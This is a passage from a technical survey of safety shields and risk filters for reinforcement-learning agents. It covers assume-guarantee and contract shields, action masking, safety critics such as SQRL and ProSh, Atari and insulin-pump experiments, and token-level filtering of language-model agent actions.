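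Requiring each shield to keep the right distance from the car ahead is not enough. A car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stops and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Under these conditions, only the last car in the line can have a shield that guarantees this distance.

Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by designing each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. The guarantees follow a fixed order from the back of the line to the front, which rules out a circular argument in which each car is safe only because the other is.

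Computing separate shields for each car takes far less time than computing one central shield. With a maximum gap of 200 metres, a central shield for three cars was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours, while one car's shield took 6.5 seconds and all nine cars could use copies of it. When the researchers reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. The cars do not need to communicate while driving.

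The designer has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which the paper calls an art. The method also aims at absolute safety, like the classical shield. A designer who accepts a small risk could divide it among the agents. If the limit for nine cars together were 1 per cent, each shield would have to keep its own car's risk over the whole run to about 0.11 per cent, assuming that the other cars keep their guarantees. The total risk would then be at most 1 per cent, by the union bound. But a car in a dangerous position could not use the shares that the others did not need.

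Separate shields can also forbid useful moves that a central shield would allow. Suppose two robots face each other at a narrow doorway, and each can wait or go. They collide only if both go, so a central shield forbids just that combination. A separate shield must assume that the other robot might go. Both shields therefore forbid going, and the robots wait forever. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) solve an abstract version of this problem with commitments. If the second robot commits to waiting, its commitment allows the first robot's shield to let the first robot go.

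They call a set of such promises, one for each agent, a contract. Unlike the cars in the line, two agents may rely on each other's promises. The program checks all the promises together to ensure that this mutual reliance is sound. It looks for situations in which each agent has its own list of allowed actions and every combination of choices from those lists leads to another such situation.

In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields keep it out of the doorways because the others might step off the plates. Under a contract that commits them to staying, the runner can go through. The program prepares a library of contracts that have passed the check, and the agents try them during training to find which one earns the most reward.

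Adalat and colleagues check each contract on a model of the whole group, including its joint actions, so the preparation can still become very large even though their method needs no central control at run time. The shields for the line of cars take only seconds to build because each one uses its own small model.

### Reading the state once

If most of a check's computation goes into interpreting the state, the shield can interpret it once and use the result for every action. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to puzzles. In the paper's largest Sudoku test, the agent sees a picture of a 5 × 5 grid with handwritten digits. It can place any of five digits in any of the 25 cells, which makes 125 actions.

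A neural network processes the picture once per move. A logical model then finds the most likely description of the grid among those that satisfy the rules. To check an action, the program only looks up whether the digit already appears in the same row or column. There are still 125 checks, but each one takes very little computation.

During training, 2.5 per cent of the games contained a forbidden move, compared with 100 per cent for a standard learner and 53.7 per cent for one that reweights actions by their safety. When Han and colleagues replaced the logical model with an ordinary neural network, the results became unstable.

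The rules must be known in advance, and although the program builds the logical model only once, the model can grow exponentially with the number of facts it describes. The method also gives no firm guarantee, because the network is still learning to read the pictures and may misread a digit. The check covers only the current move, so a digit can obey every rule now and still make the puzzle impossible to finish.

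### Sets of continuous actions

For continuous actions, a shield can calculate a set of safe actions at once. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues do this with a continuous counterpart of the classical shield's winning region. If the model covers everything the real system might do, the set may leave out some safe actions but never includes an unsafe one.

Shrinking the range of each action component works well if the safe set is a box. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

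This distinction matters for a drone with two rotors. The sum of the two thrusts makes it climb, and the difference between them makes it tilt. Suppose each thrust ranges from −1 to 1, measured from its middle setting, and the drone is safe only if the two differ by at most 0.4. The safe settings form a diagonal strip that covers 36 per cent of the full range. The largest box that fits inside the strip covers only 4 per cent. If the box is centred on zero, it limits each thrust to between −0.2 and 0.2, so the drone cannot climb at full power even though that is safe.

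Stolz and colleagues offer three ways to keep the agent inside such a set. The ray mask moves each proposed action *a* towards the centre *c* of the safe set:

*a′* = *c* + (*d*<sub>safe</sub> / *d*<sub>all</sub>) × (*a* − *c*).

Here *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in the direction of *a*, and *d*<sub>all</sub> is the distance to the edge of the full range in the same direction. For the drone, full thrust on one rotor only, (1, 0), becomes (0.4, 0), while full thrust on both, (1, 1), stays the same.

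The generator mask gives the agent different controls. For the drone, these could be a common thrust of up to 0.8 for both rotors and a separate adjustment of up to 0.2 for each. Any combination is safe, because the adjustments can make the rotors differ by at most 0.4. The distributional mask removes every action outside the safe set and keeps the policy's probabilities for the rest in their original proportions. To draw one of the remaining actions, the program has to take a long random walk through the set.

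In a test with a walking robot with six action components, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as a learner without a mask, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out of that test. In a simple navigation task, the average score was −71 without a mask, −20 with the ray mask and 19 with the generator mask. The researchers also tried boxes for a drone with two rotors, but the program often found no suitable box.

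These times do not include computing the safe set. In the navigation and drone tests, the program had to solve an optimisation problem to find the set, and Stolz and colleagues note that a precise set may take more time to compute than the faster learning saves. The masks guarantee only that the action lies in the set, so they are only as safe as the set.

The set must also be in one piece, so when an obstacle is straight ahead of the car, a convex set can include the safe angles on only one side. The same problem can arise with probabilities, since the angles with a risk below 5 per cent may form two ranges even if no angle is completely safe.

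### Whole stretches of behaviour

Ascari and colleagues apply the shield less often by grouping actions into options. An option is a stretch of behaviour, such as "drive to the next intersection", with its own policy for choosing actions and its own rule for when to stop. The agent chooses again only when the option ends. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, estimates the probability that an entire option will be safe.

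Let *p*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that a single action is safe, which the program calculates from logical rules. Let *β<sub>o</sub>*(*s′*) be the probability that option *o* ends when the agent reaches state *s′*. The probability *S*(*s*, *o*) that the whole option is safe from state *s* is then

*S*(*s*, *o*) = E[ *p*(*s*, *a*) × ( *β<sub>o</sub>*(*s′*) + (1 − *β<sub>o</sub>*(*s′*)) × *S*(*s′*, *o*) ) ],

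where E is the average over the option's next action and the state that follows. In words, the next action must be safe, and then either the option ends or the rest of it must be safe as well. The formula does not search for the safest later action, because the option's own policy determines what the agent does.

Suppose the option "take the corridor slowly" consists of two actions that are safe with probabilities 0.99 and 0.98. The whole option is safe with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, so its risk is 0.0298. This is the same as the lowest risk of taking the corridor in the earlier example.

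Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if no option can last longer than some number of steps *N*. A program can start from any guess and reach the solution after at most *N* rounds, because by then every option has ended and the guess no longer affects the result.

Computing the average requires a model of the environment. Without one, a learned function called a critic estimates *S* from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous state a little towards

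*p*(*s*, *a*) × ( *β<sub>o</sub>*(*s′*) + (1 − *β<sub>o</sub>*(*s′*)) × current estimate for *s′* ).

Suppose both estimates for the corridor option start at 0.5, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. On the first run, the target at Start is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the estimate there hardly changes. The estimate inside the corridor rises to 0.548, because the option ends at the goal and the target is 0.98. On later runs, this higher value gradually raises the estimate at Start. The critic can learn from any choice of options, since an option's safety does not depend on what the agent chooses next. The shield then uses the estimates to reweight the options, just as other shields reweight single actions.

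The researchers tested the method in a simulated city where an agent must drive to a goal. Its basic actions are left, right, up, down and stop. Each of its four options takes it to the next intersection in one direction. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that the agent must avoid. On the smaller map, the agent has a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its previous action, which simulates failing to brake in time.

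Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten different random seeds. On the larger map, a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 87 per cent compared with an unshielded learner using the same options, and by 83 per cent compared with one that also had a cost limit. A critic trained beforehand almost eliminated violations. Several other methods, including reweighting single actions, also had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

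Every method learned to reach the goal on the smaller map, so the option shield can be compared more fairly with reweighting single actions. It had 75 per cent fewer violations when its critic learned during training, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic was trained beforehand. A shield that checks only the next action reacts when a pedestrian is in the next square, but by then braking may fail. The option critic learns to avoid driving towards pedestrians.

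The option shield added a moderate amount of computation. On the larger map, 100,000 steps took 156 seconds with the option shield and a critic that learned during training, 115 seconds with the same options and no shield, and 182 seconds with reweighting of single actions. On the smaller map, the option shield was the slowest of the three, at 193 seconds compared with 109 and 126.

Four options are only one fewer than five actions, so the saving in this test came from making fewer decisions and from estimating the safety of a whole street at once. The saving could be much greater for an agent with thousands of actions, but someone would first have to find a few options that are good enough for the task. Ascari and colleagues assume that the options are given. Options also restrict the agent, which in this test could not stop or turn back between intersections.

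The estimates cover only the current option. An option that leads safely to an intersection gets a high rating even if every street beyond it is dangerous. The proof applies to the exact recursion, not to a neural network's estimates of it. Reweighting makes dangerous options less likely but does not rule them out. Training a critic beforehand also requires driving data, which could be dangerous to collect outside a simulator.

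The experiments also assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors make no errors. The critic learns from the rules' ratings of single actions, not from actual accidents. If a rule is wrong or a sensor regularly misses pedestrians, more training will only make the critic reproduce the error more accurately.

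## Scoring only the actions the policy proposes

Even when a controller has 390,625 joint moves, its policy favours a small number of them. A filter can score the risk of only those moves, because the controller would never make the others. The work per decision then depends on how many moves the policy proposes, regardless of how many exist.

### The candidate procedure

Most filters of this kind work as follows:

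1. The policy proposes *k* actions, usually by drawing them at random with its own probabilities.
2. A simulation or a risk predictor gives each proposal a risk score.
3. The filter drops every proposal that scores above a threshold.
4. The agent executes one of the remaining proposals.
5. If none remain, the agent executes a fallback action.

With 20 proposals, the eight robots need 20 risk scores per decision instead of 390,625. But sometimes none of the proposals passes. If each one passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* proposals fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

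| Chance that one proposal passes | All of 10 fail | All of 20 fail | Proposals needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 21 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 44 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 459 |

The formula does not depend on the number of available actions, so a policy with a million actions needs only seven proposals if half of its choices are acceptable. However, *p* tends to be lowest when the agent is in danger, because few actions are safe then. The formula also applies only if the policy chooses at random. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state would propose that action all 20 times, so the filter has to add some random variation.

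Suppose the robot at Start jumps nine times out of ten and splits its other choices between the corridor and the yard. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 proposals, there is a 12 per cent chance that all the proposals are jumps. If the fallback is the least risky proposal, the robot then jumps. This is much better than reweighting, which left the same robot jumping 87 per cent of the time, but checking every action would have ruled out the jump completely.

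The fallback can also come from a separate policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovery policies, which learn to guide the agent out of risky regions and take over when the main policy is about to lead it into danger. They are especially useful where danger is easier to recognise than the best behaviour.

### Trying the action in the real game

The most direct way to score a proposed action is to try it in a simulator. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues did this for Atari 2600 games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). Nobody has a usable MDP for these games because their rules are embedded in old program code, but an emulator can play a few moves ahead and then return to the current position.

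Their shield starts by simulating the policy's own choices for *H* steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent takes the first of those actions. Otherwise, the shield returns to the current position, explores other paths, and picks the action the policy ranks highest among those that can still lead to *H* safe steps. If no such action exists, the agent takes the policy's original choice.

The emulator is deterministic, so a single run shows exactly what a sequence of moves does. Usually the policy's own path is safe and one simulation is enough. The program needs many simulations mainly when the agent is in danger, and in the worst case it has to try every sequence. With 18 actions and five steps, that is 18<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.9 million sequences.

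The researchers wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and tested seven trained agents without a shield. Every agent broke 24 of the rules. Some of these were easy to obey. In Assault, the player can keep the gun from overheating by not firing for a moment. The researchers then gave two of the agents a shield that looked five steps ahead. In all 30 test runs, both agents obeyed every rule whose violation could still be safely avoided shortly beforehand.

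The shield did much less for the other rules. One agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield, and the other broke 21. In the bowling game, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw, far beyond any horizon this method can search.

### Trying the action in a learned model

Most robots have no emulator, but a shield can use a world model instead. This is a neural network that learns from experience to predict how the environment will respond, using a compressed description of the state. Latent shielding, an early method that uses a world model, simulates the agent's policy in it for 15 steps. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds a learned backup policy and a way to look further ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) develops this into a general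 method that needs labels for unsafe states but no model of the environment in advance.

The shield simulates the proposed action 512 times, with the current policy choosing the actions that follow. It accepts the action if at least 99 per cent of the runs stay safe, which allows up to five unsafe runs. Otherwise the backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action. With 15 steps per run, one decision takes 7,680 simulated steps, regardless of how many actions are available to the agent.

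The actual aim is a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, and the other nine percentage points are a margin for error. If the world model were perfect, the estimate would fall within this margin with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires four times as many runs for the same confidence, so 512 runs guarantee only about 75 per cent confidence.

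The theorem also requires the model's errors to be small, because they add up from step to step. Over 30 steps, the predicted probability of any event in the next step may be wrong by at most 0.09/30 = 0.003, in every state. The paper includes a formula for how much data is enough to learn a simple model this accurately. For 95 per cent confidence in a grid world with five actions and four possible next positions, the formula gives about 12 million trials of each commonly used action in each state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong, and suggest that it may matter only in states relevant to safety.

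### Looking beyond the end of the simulation

To look 30 steps ahead without simulating all 30, Goodall and Belardinelli add a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the penalties for violations after the simulation ends. Later violations have smaller penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a violation at the first step and falls by 1 per cent with each further step. At step 30 it is 0.99<sup>29</sup>, or about 0.75, so a run with a total penalty below that contains no violation in the first 30 steps. The shield adds the simulated penalties for the first 15 steps to the critic's estimate for the rest.

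The critic estimates an average, so it cannot distinguish a likely violation soon from a certain one much later. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a violation immediately after the simulation ends, the critic adds at most 0.70, and the shield counts the run as safe. The method also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which prevents excessive caution but makes an underestimate more likely.

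Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, training each agent for ten million steps. The unshielded agent used the same kind of world model as the shielded one.

| Game | Violations without / with shield | Best score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 / 12,638 | 14,738 / 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 / 66,248 | 24 / 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 / 132,147 | 2,369 / 2,367 |
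| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 / 10,936 | 97,000 / 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 / 40,147 | 4,860 / 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21 to 97 per cent, and scores stayed about the same or rose. In these games, avoiding violations generally helps the player score. The researchers trained each agent only once per game, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, an older agent with no world model and no shield had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent.

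The method had more trouble in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks with continuous controls. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that results varied widely from run to run. They suspect that the policy and the shield were working against each other. The shortest route to the goal leads through a hazard, so the policy keeps steering towards the hazard and the shield keeps braking.

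They reduced the problem by penalising the policy for predicted violations during training. The next table compares the simplest penalty with a learner that uses a world model and a cost limit but no shield. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Violations, cost limit / shield | Reward, cost limit / shield |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 24,996 / 9,354 | 19.2 / 17.3 |
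| Point robot, harder course | 52,157 / 29,720 | 15.8 / 10.6 |
| Car | 28,639 / 11,423 | 11.2 / 8.9 |

Here safety and reward conflict, and the shielded agents learned more slowly. In a training run ten times as long, the agent with the simplest penalty became unstable, while the agents with two more elaborate penalties were more stable.

### Learning the risk directly

A safety critic can also replace the simulation altogether. One evaluation of a neural network then gives the risk of an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define this risk by the equation

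*Q<sup>π</sup>*(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) × *γ* × E[*Q<sup>π</sup>*(*s′*, *a′*)].

*I*(*s*) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the next state *s′* and the action *a′* that the policy *π* picks there. The discount *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later failures. An equation like this, which defines a value now in terms of the value one step later, is called a Bellman equation. The program trains the critic from experience, as it does the option critic.

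The exact risks in a shield's table are calculated assuming the safest later behaviour, while a critic averages over what a particular policy does. For a robot that always goes fast in the corridor, an exact critic with *γ* = 1 gives the corridor a risk of 0.109, compared with 0.0298 in the table.

With a threshold of 0.10, the filter then sends this robot through the yard, whereas the same threshold applied to the table's figures would let the robot exceed the limit. As with worst-case risks, however, the filter also blocks the safest route.

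The critic's estimates become outdated whenever the policy changes, so the critic must keep training alongside the policy. Discounting also distorts the estimates. With *γ* = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores only 0.12, so a 5 per cent threshold on the score does not mean a 5 per cent risk of a crash.

### Practising before the real task

A critic needs examples of failures to learn what causes them. SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, first trains the critic while the robot practises an easier task where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator. The robot then learns the real task while the critic filters its actions.

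Early in training, the robot moves almost at random and falls soon after even a careful step. A critic trained on all this experience would rate careful steps as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it only on runs in which the critic filters the robot's actions. In these runs the robot picks actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, because they are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

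During the real task, the program draws *k* actions from the policy and removes those above the risk threshold. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none remain, the robot takes the proposed action with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect during the rest of the episode.

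Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot tries during the real task respects the threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The practice data cover all the states and actions that occur in the real task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

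The proof relies on these assumptions, but the experiments do not. Even the corridor example breaks one, because entering the corridor causes a crash with probability 0.01, below a threshold of 0.05. The assumption about practice data is also hard to satisfy, because the method is meant to prepare the robot for a different task.

The researchers tested SQRL in three simulations. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1 per cent of episodes. In the second task, a four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but a learner without the critic turned it more successfully.

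The threshold affected behaviour as intended. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. The failure rates cover only the real task, so anyone who has to practise with real hardware would also need to count the damage done during practice.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by making the critic overestimate risk. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, but unfamiliar ones get higher risk estimates.

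The agent draws up to 100 actions and looks for one below the threshold. The threshold depends on how training is going:

*ε* = (1 − *γ*) × (*χ* − *V̂*),

where *χ* is the highest acceptable failure rate per episode and *V̂* is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With *γ* = 0.99, an acceptable rate of 10 per cent and an actual rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If the actual rate exceeds 10 per cent, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass.

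The threshold may matter little in practice. The agent takes the proposal with the lowest estimated risk whether or not any proposals pass, so the threshold has no effect on the choice when the program draws all 100 proposals before deciding. This rule is more cautious than SQRL's, which follows the policy's preferences among the actions that pass.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a limit on the failure rate after each update of the policy. The limit is the acceptable rate *χ* plus an allowance for sampling error, minus a term for the critic's overestimation, plus a term for the change in the policy:

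√(2*δ*) × *γ* × *ε<sub>C</sub>* / (1 − *γ*)².

*δ* limits how far each update may change the policy, and *ε<sub>C</sub>* is the largest average change in risk that the update causes in any state. With *γ* = 0.99 and both quantities at 0.01, this term is about 14. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound excludes no failure rate unless the critic overestimates by enough to cancel the term. The bound becomes informative only with much smaller updates or a shorter effective horizon.

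In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. It cannot avoid failures entirely, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of danger learns about it only by failing.

### Adding a risk budget

SQRL and conservative critics assess each action separately. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a budget for the whole run, as in the earlier method with exact risks, but uses a learned critic instead of a model. This critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action, so unlike SQRL's critic, it assumes the safest later behaviour. A conference version of *ProSh* (2026) presents the same approach in brief.

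In ProSh, the policy proposes two actions, with a probability and a budget for each. If their average budget exceeds what the agent has left, the shield mixes in a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, rather than rejecting the proposed actions outright. It gives the backup just enough probability to bring the average down to the limit.

Suppose a crash costs 1, nothing is discounted, and the robot at Start has a budget of 0.10. The policy proposes the jump and the corridor with equal probability. Their lowest achievable risks are 0.30 and 0.0298, which average 0.1649. The backup action is the corridor, so the shield has to choose it with probability

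*λ* = (0.1649 − 0.10) / (0.1649 − 0.0298) = 0.48.

In the remaining cases the robot follows its original plan. Overall, it now jumps 26 per cent of the time and takes the corridor 74 per cent of the time, for an average risk of 0.26 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.0298 = 0.10. The shield needs only three estimates, however many actions exist. But it only limits how often the robot jumps, so this method is unsuitable if a single jump is unacceptable.

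The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected cost of a run is at most

initial budget + 2Δ / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the second term is 0.2, so a run with a budget of 0.10 could have an expected cost of 0.30. The designer can compensate by setting a lower initial budget, but has to know how large the error is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the error shrinks to zero as training continues. They prove that the method can reach the best possible reward only for environments without randomness.

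The experiments compared ProSh with five other methods on six simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. In two tasks, a robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit, and ProSh kept the cost below its limit throughout training. In two others, a vehicle has to circle without leaving an area, and ProSh met the cost limit after a short initial period. In the last two, which were harder, a vehicle drives to a goal past hazards. The average cost stayed within the limit, but part of the spread between runs was above it.

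Only one other method was as consistently safe as ProSh. It earned more reward than ProSh in one of the running tasks but almost none in the goal tasks. Two less safe methods earned slightly more than ProSh with the car in the goal task. The costs in these tests are totals over an episode, such as the time spent in hazardous areas, so they measure how well the agent kept to a budget, not the probability of a crash.

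### Scoring every action in a short list

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk predictor to tasks in which the controller cannot observe everything that matters. An insulin pump, for example, cannot measure how much of a meal the patient has already absorbed. The standard solution is belief-space planning, in which the controller tracks the probability of each possible hidden state and plans ahead from these probabilities. This requires a good model and a lot of computation.

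Liu and colleagues use a summary of recent measurements and actions instead. For each available action *a*, one network estimates the risk *ρ*(*a*) of a violation in the near future. Five other networks estimate how much reward the action will earn. The controller combines the highest of these five estimates, *Q*<sup>+</sup>, with the lowest, *Q*<sup>−</sup>:

*Q*<sup>gate</sup>(*a*) = (1 − *ρ*(*a*)) × *Q*<sup>+</sup>(*a*) + *ρ*(*a*) × *Q*<sup>−</sup>(*a*).

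It removes actions with a risk above 0.25 and takes the remaining one with the highest combined value. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest risk.

Suppose a small dose of insulin has a risk of 0.05 and reward estimates between 8 and 10, and a larger dose has a risk of 0.24 and estimates between 4 and 11.5. Both pass the threshold. The combined values are 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9 for the small dose and 0.76 × 11.5 + 0.24 × 4 = 9.7 for the larger one. The controller gives the small dose, although the larger one has the higher optimistic estimate. The rule relies heavily on the risk network, because an action with a low predicted risk gets a score close to its optimistic estimate.

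The researchers tested the method on virtual diabetes patients, ten per group, over 14 days. The next table shows the percentage of time their blood sugar was in the target range, too low, and too high.

| Controller | Adults: in range / low / high | Adolescents: in range / low / high | Total run time, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0 / 4.2 / 13.8 | 71.6 / 11.2 / 17.2 | 144 s |
| Belief-space planning | 74.4 / 11.6 / 14.0 | 56.9 / 10.0 / 33.1 | 1,351 s |
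| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 77.3 / 2.2 / 20.5 | 65.7 / 13.8 / 20.5 | 83 s |
| Conventional feedback controller (PID) | 80.4 / 9.7 / 10.0 | 66.6 / 20.3 / 13.1 | 81 s |

Risk gating kept patients in the target blood sugar range longest, and each decision took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 61.9 for belief-space planning. But the safety results are mixed, because adults spent almost twice as long with low blood sugar, the more immediate danger, as they did under standard reinforcement learning. Results also varied greatly between patients. The standard deviation of adults' time in range was 12 percentage points, and the lead over the feedback controller is small relative to that variation.

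Hand-written rules also stopped the insulin when blood sugar was clearly too low or falling, and a simple controller chose the doses at the start of training. The experiment does not separate their effects from those of the risk network.

In two simulated navigation tasks, the method reduced the safety cost by about two-thirds compared with standard reinforcement learning and earned a little less than half the reward. Some other methods had lower safety costs but earned less reward, and two of them had negative average rewards in the goal task.

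The candidate actions in Liu and colleagues' method are a small fixed set, such as a list of possible doses, and their controller scores every one. This saves the work of planning ahead, but with 390,625 joint moves, the controller would still have to score all of them at every decision. A designer could instead apply the same formula to a sample of the policy's proposals, but might miss the best ones.

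### Shields and predictors on the same task

The best evidence for choosing between a full shield and a predictor would come from testing both on the same task. Goodall and Belardinelli considered such a comparison for their Atari games, but found the classical and emulator-based shields too unwieldy to use during training.

The two Atari studies share some games and rules. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, one rule forbids stepping off the court. Looking five steps ahead with the emulator was enough to prevent this in the test runs, while the learner with the world model had 66,248 violations. But that total also includes violations of a second rule, and the learner had to learn both the game and the model from scratch, whereas the emulator was used to protect agents that had finished training. The difference shows the value of an exact simulator more than the safety lost by checking fewer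 actions.

The insulin experiment compares a predictor with belief-space planning, which plans from a model of the patient. The predictor was 14 times as fast per decision and gave better results overall, although adolescents spent slightly more time with low blood sugar with the predictor. But belief-space planning isn't a shield, and its results depend on how well its model describes the patient.

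A more informative experiment would use a model small enough to compute every action's risk exactly. Researchers could run the same agent with the full risk table and with a critic that scores 20 proposals, then repeat the comparison with more actions. They could then measure separately how much safety the agent loses because the critic is wrong and how much because the policy did not propose a safe action.

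### Safe actions that the policy misses

Even with a perfect critic, the filter cannot choose a safe action that the policy never proposes. If the policy always proposes the jump, all 20 candidates at Start are jumps, so the filter can only choose a jump. A full check would find the corridor, which is ten times safer. The problem can persist during training, because an agent that never tries an action never learns that it is safe.

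Adding random proposals helps when safe actions are common. If only one action in a thousand is safe, 20 random proposals have about a 2 per cent chance of including a safe one. A backup policy is more useful when safe actions are this rare, because it looks for them independently of the main policy. This is why approximate model-based shielding and ProSh both train one.

The filter can also replace a proposed action with a safe one nearby, as some shields for continuous actions do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict safety over several future steps, then changes the action only as much as needed to satisfy the critic. This can find safe actions the policy did not propose, but it helps little with a list of unrelated actions, where "nearby" has no clear meaning.

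None of these remedies restores the guarantee of a shield with exact risks. That guarantee depends on the model being right, and a designer can at least examine the model. With a critic, the errors must be small in every situation the agent meets, including those missing from the training data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes that systems which screen candidate actions typically use the critic's confidence as a score, without a guaranteed error rate. Its own design uses a learned critic to rank the candidates, then passes them to a separate shield built for the particular type of robot, with a series of fallbacks. The critic can still be wrong about which action is best, but the shield checks separately whether that action is safe.

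## Filtering the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It may run a command, send a message, or make a tool call (a structured request to another program, such as to delete a file). The model builds all of these from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>100</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens. A program can list the 390,625 joint moves of the eight robots, but listing 10<sup>100</sup> strings at a billion per second would take 10<sup>91</sup> seconds.

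Most of these strings are nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. The relative rule, the additive margin and a fallback to the safest action all need every action's risk, so they can't work here, but a fixed threshold still works.

A filter can measure risk at three points:

| What the filter scores | How many scores | What the score can draw on | What it tends to miss |
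|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | One for every token in the vocabulary | The text so far | What the finished command will do |
| Complete proposed action | One per proposal | The command and the user's request | Effects that the command does not reveal |
| State of the task | One | The facts the designer chose to track | Differences between the actions possible in that state |

### Scoring the next token

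A language model already calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a token-level filter can process the whole list. But a token's risk depends on everything that may follow it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, avoids searching all possible texts by giving each token a budget that limits how far the model's probabilities may depart from those of a safer model. Together, the budgets limit the departure over the whole text.

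*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) estimates the risk of the continuations directly. The method reweights tokens as probabilistic logic shields reweight a robot's actions, multiplying the model's probability for each token by the probability that the finished text will be acceptable if that token is chosen. Suppose that after "delete the", a model gives "draft" a probability of 0.7 and "backup" 0.3, and that the finished text will be acceptable with probability 0.9 after "draft" and 0.1 after "backup". The products are 0.63 and 0.03, so after rescaling, the probability of "backup" falls from 30 to about 5 per cent.

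To calculate the second factor, the researchers train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. It produces text by moving at random between a limited number of hidden states and choosing a token in each one. They also give every token *x* a fixed weight *w*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and score a text by multiplying its weights. The expected score of everything after position *t*, given hidden state *z*, is then

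*E<sub>t</sub>*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> *P*(*z′* | *z*) × [Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x* | *z′*) *w*(*x*)] × *E*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*z′*).

Like value iteration, this works backwards and reuses earlier results, so the program never has to explore each continuation separately.

In a test with 10,000 prompts, the language model GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 25.4 to 2.6 per cent, while generation took about 1.1 times as long. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) improves the predictions by reusing the language model's internal state, and the computation per token stays nearly constant.

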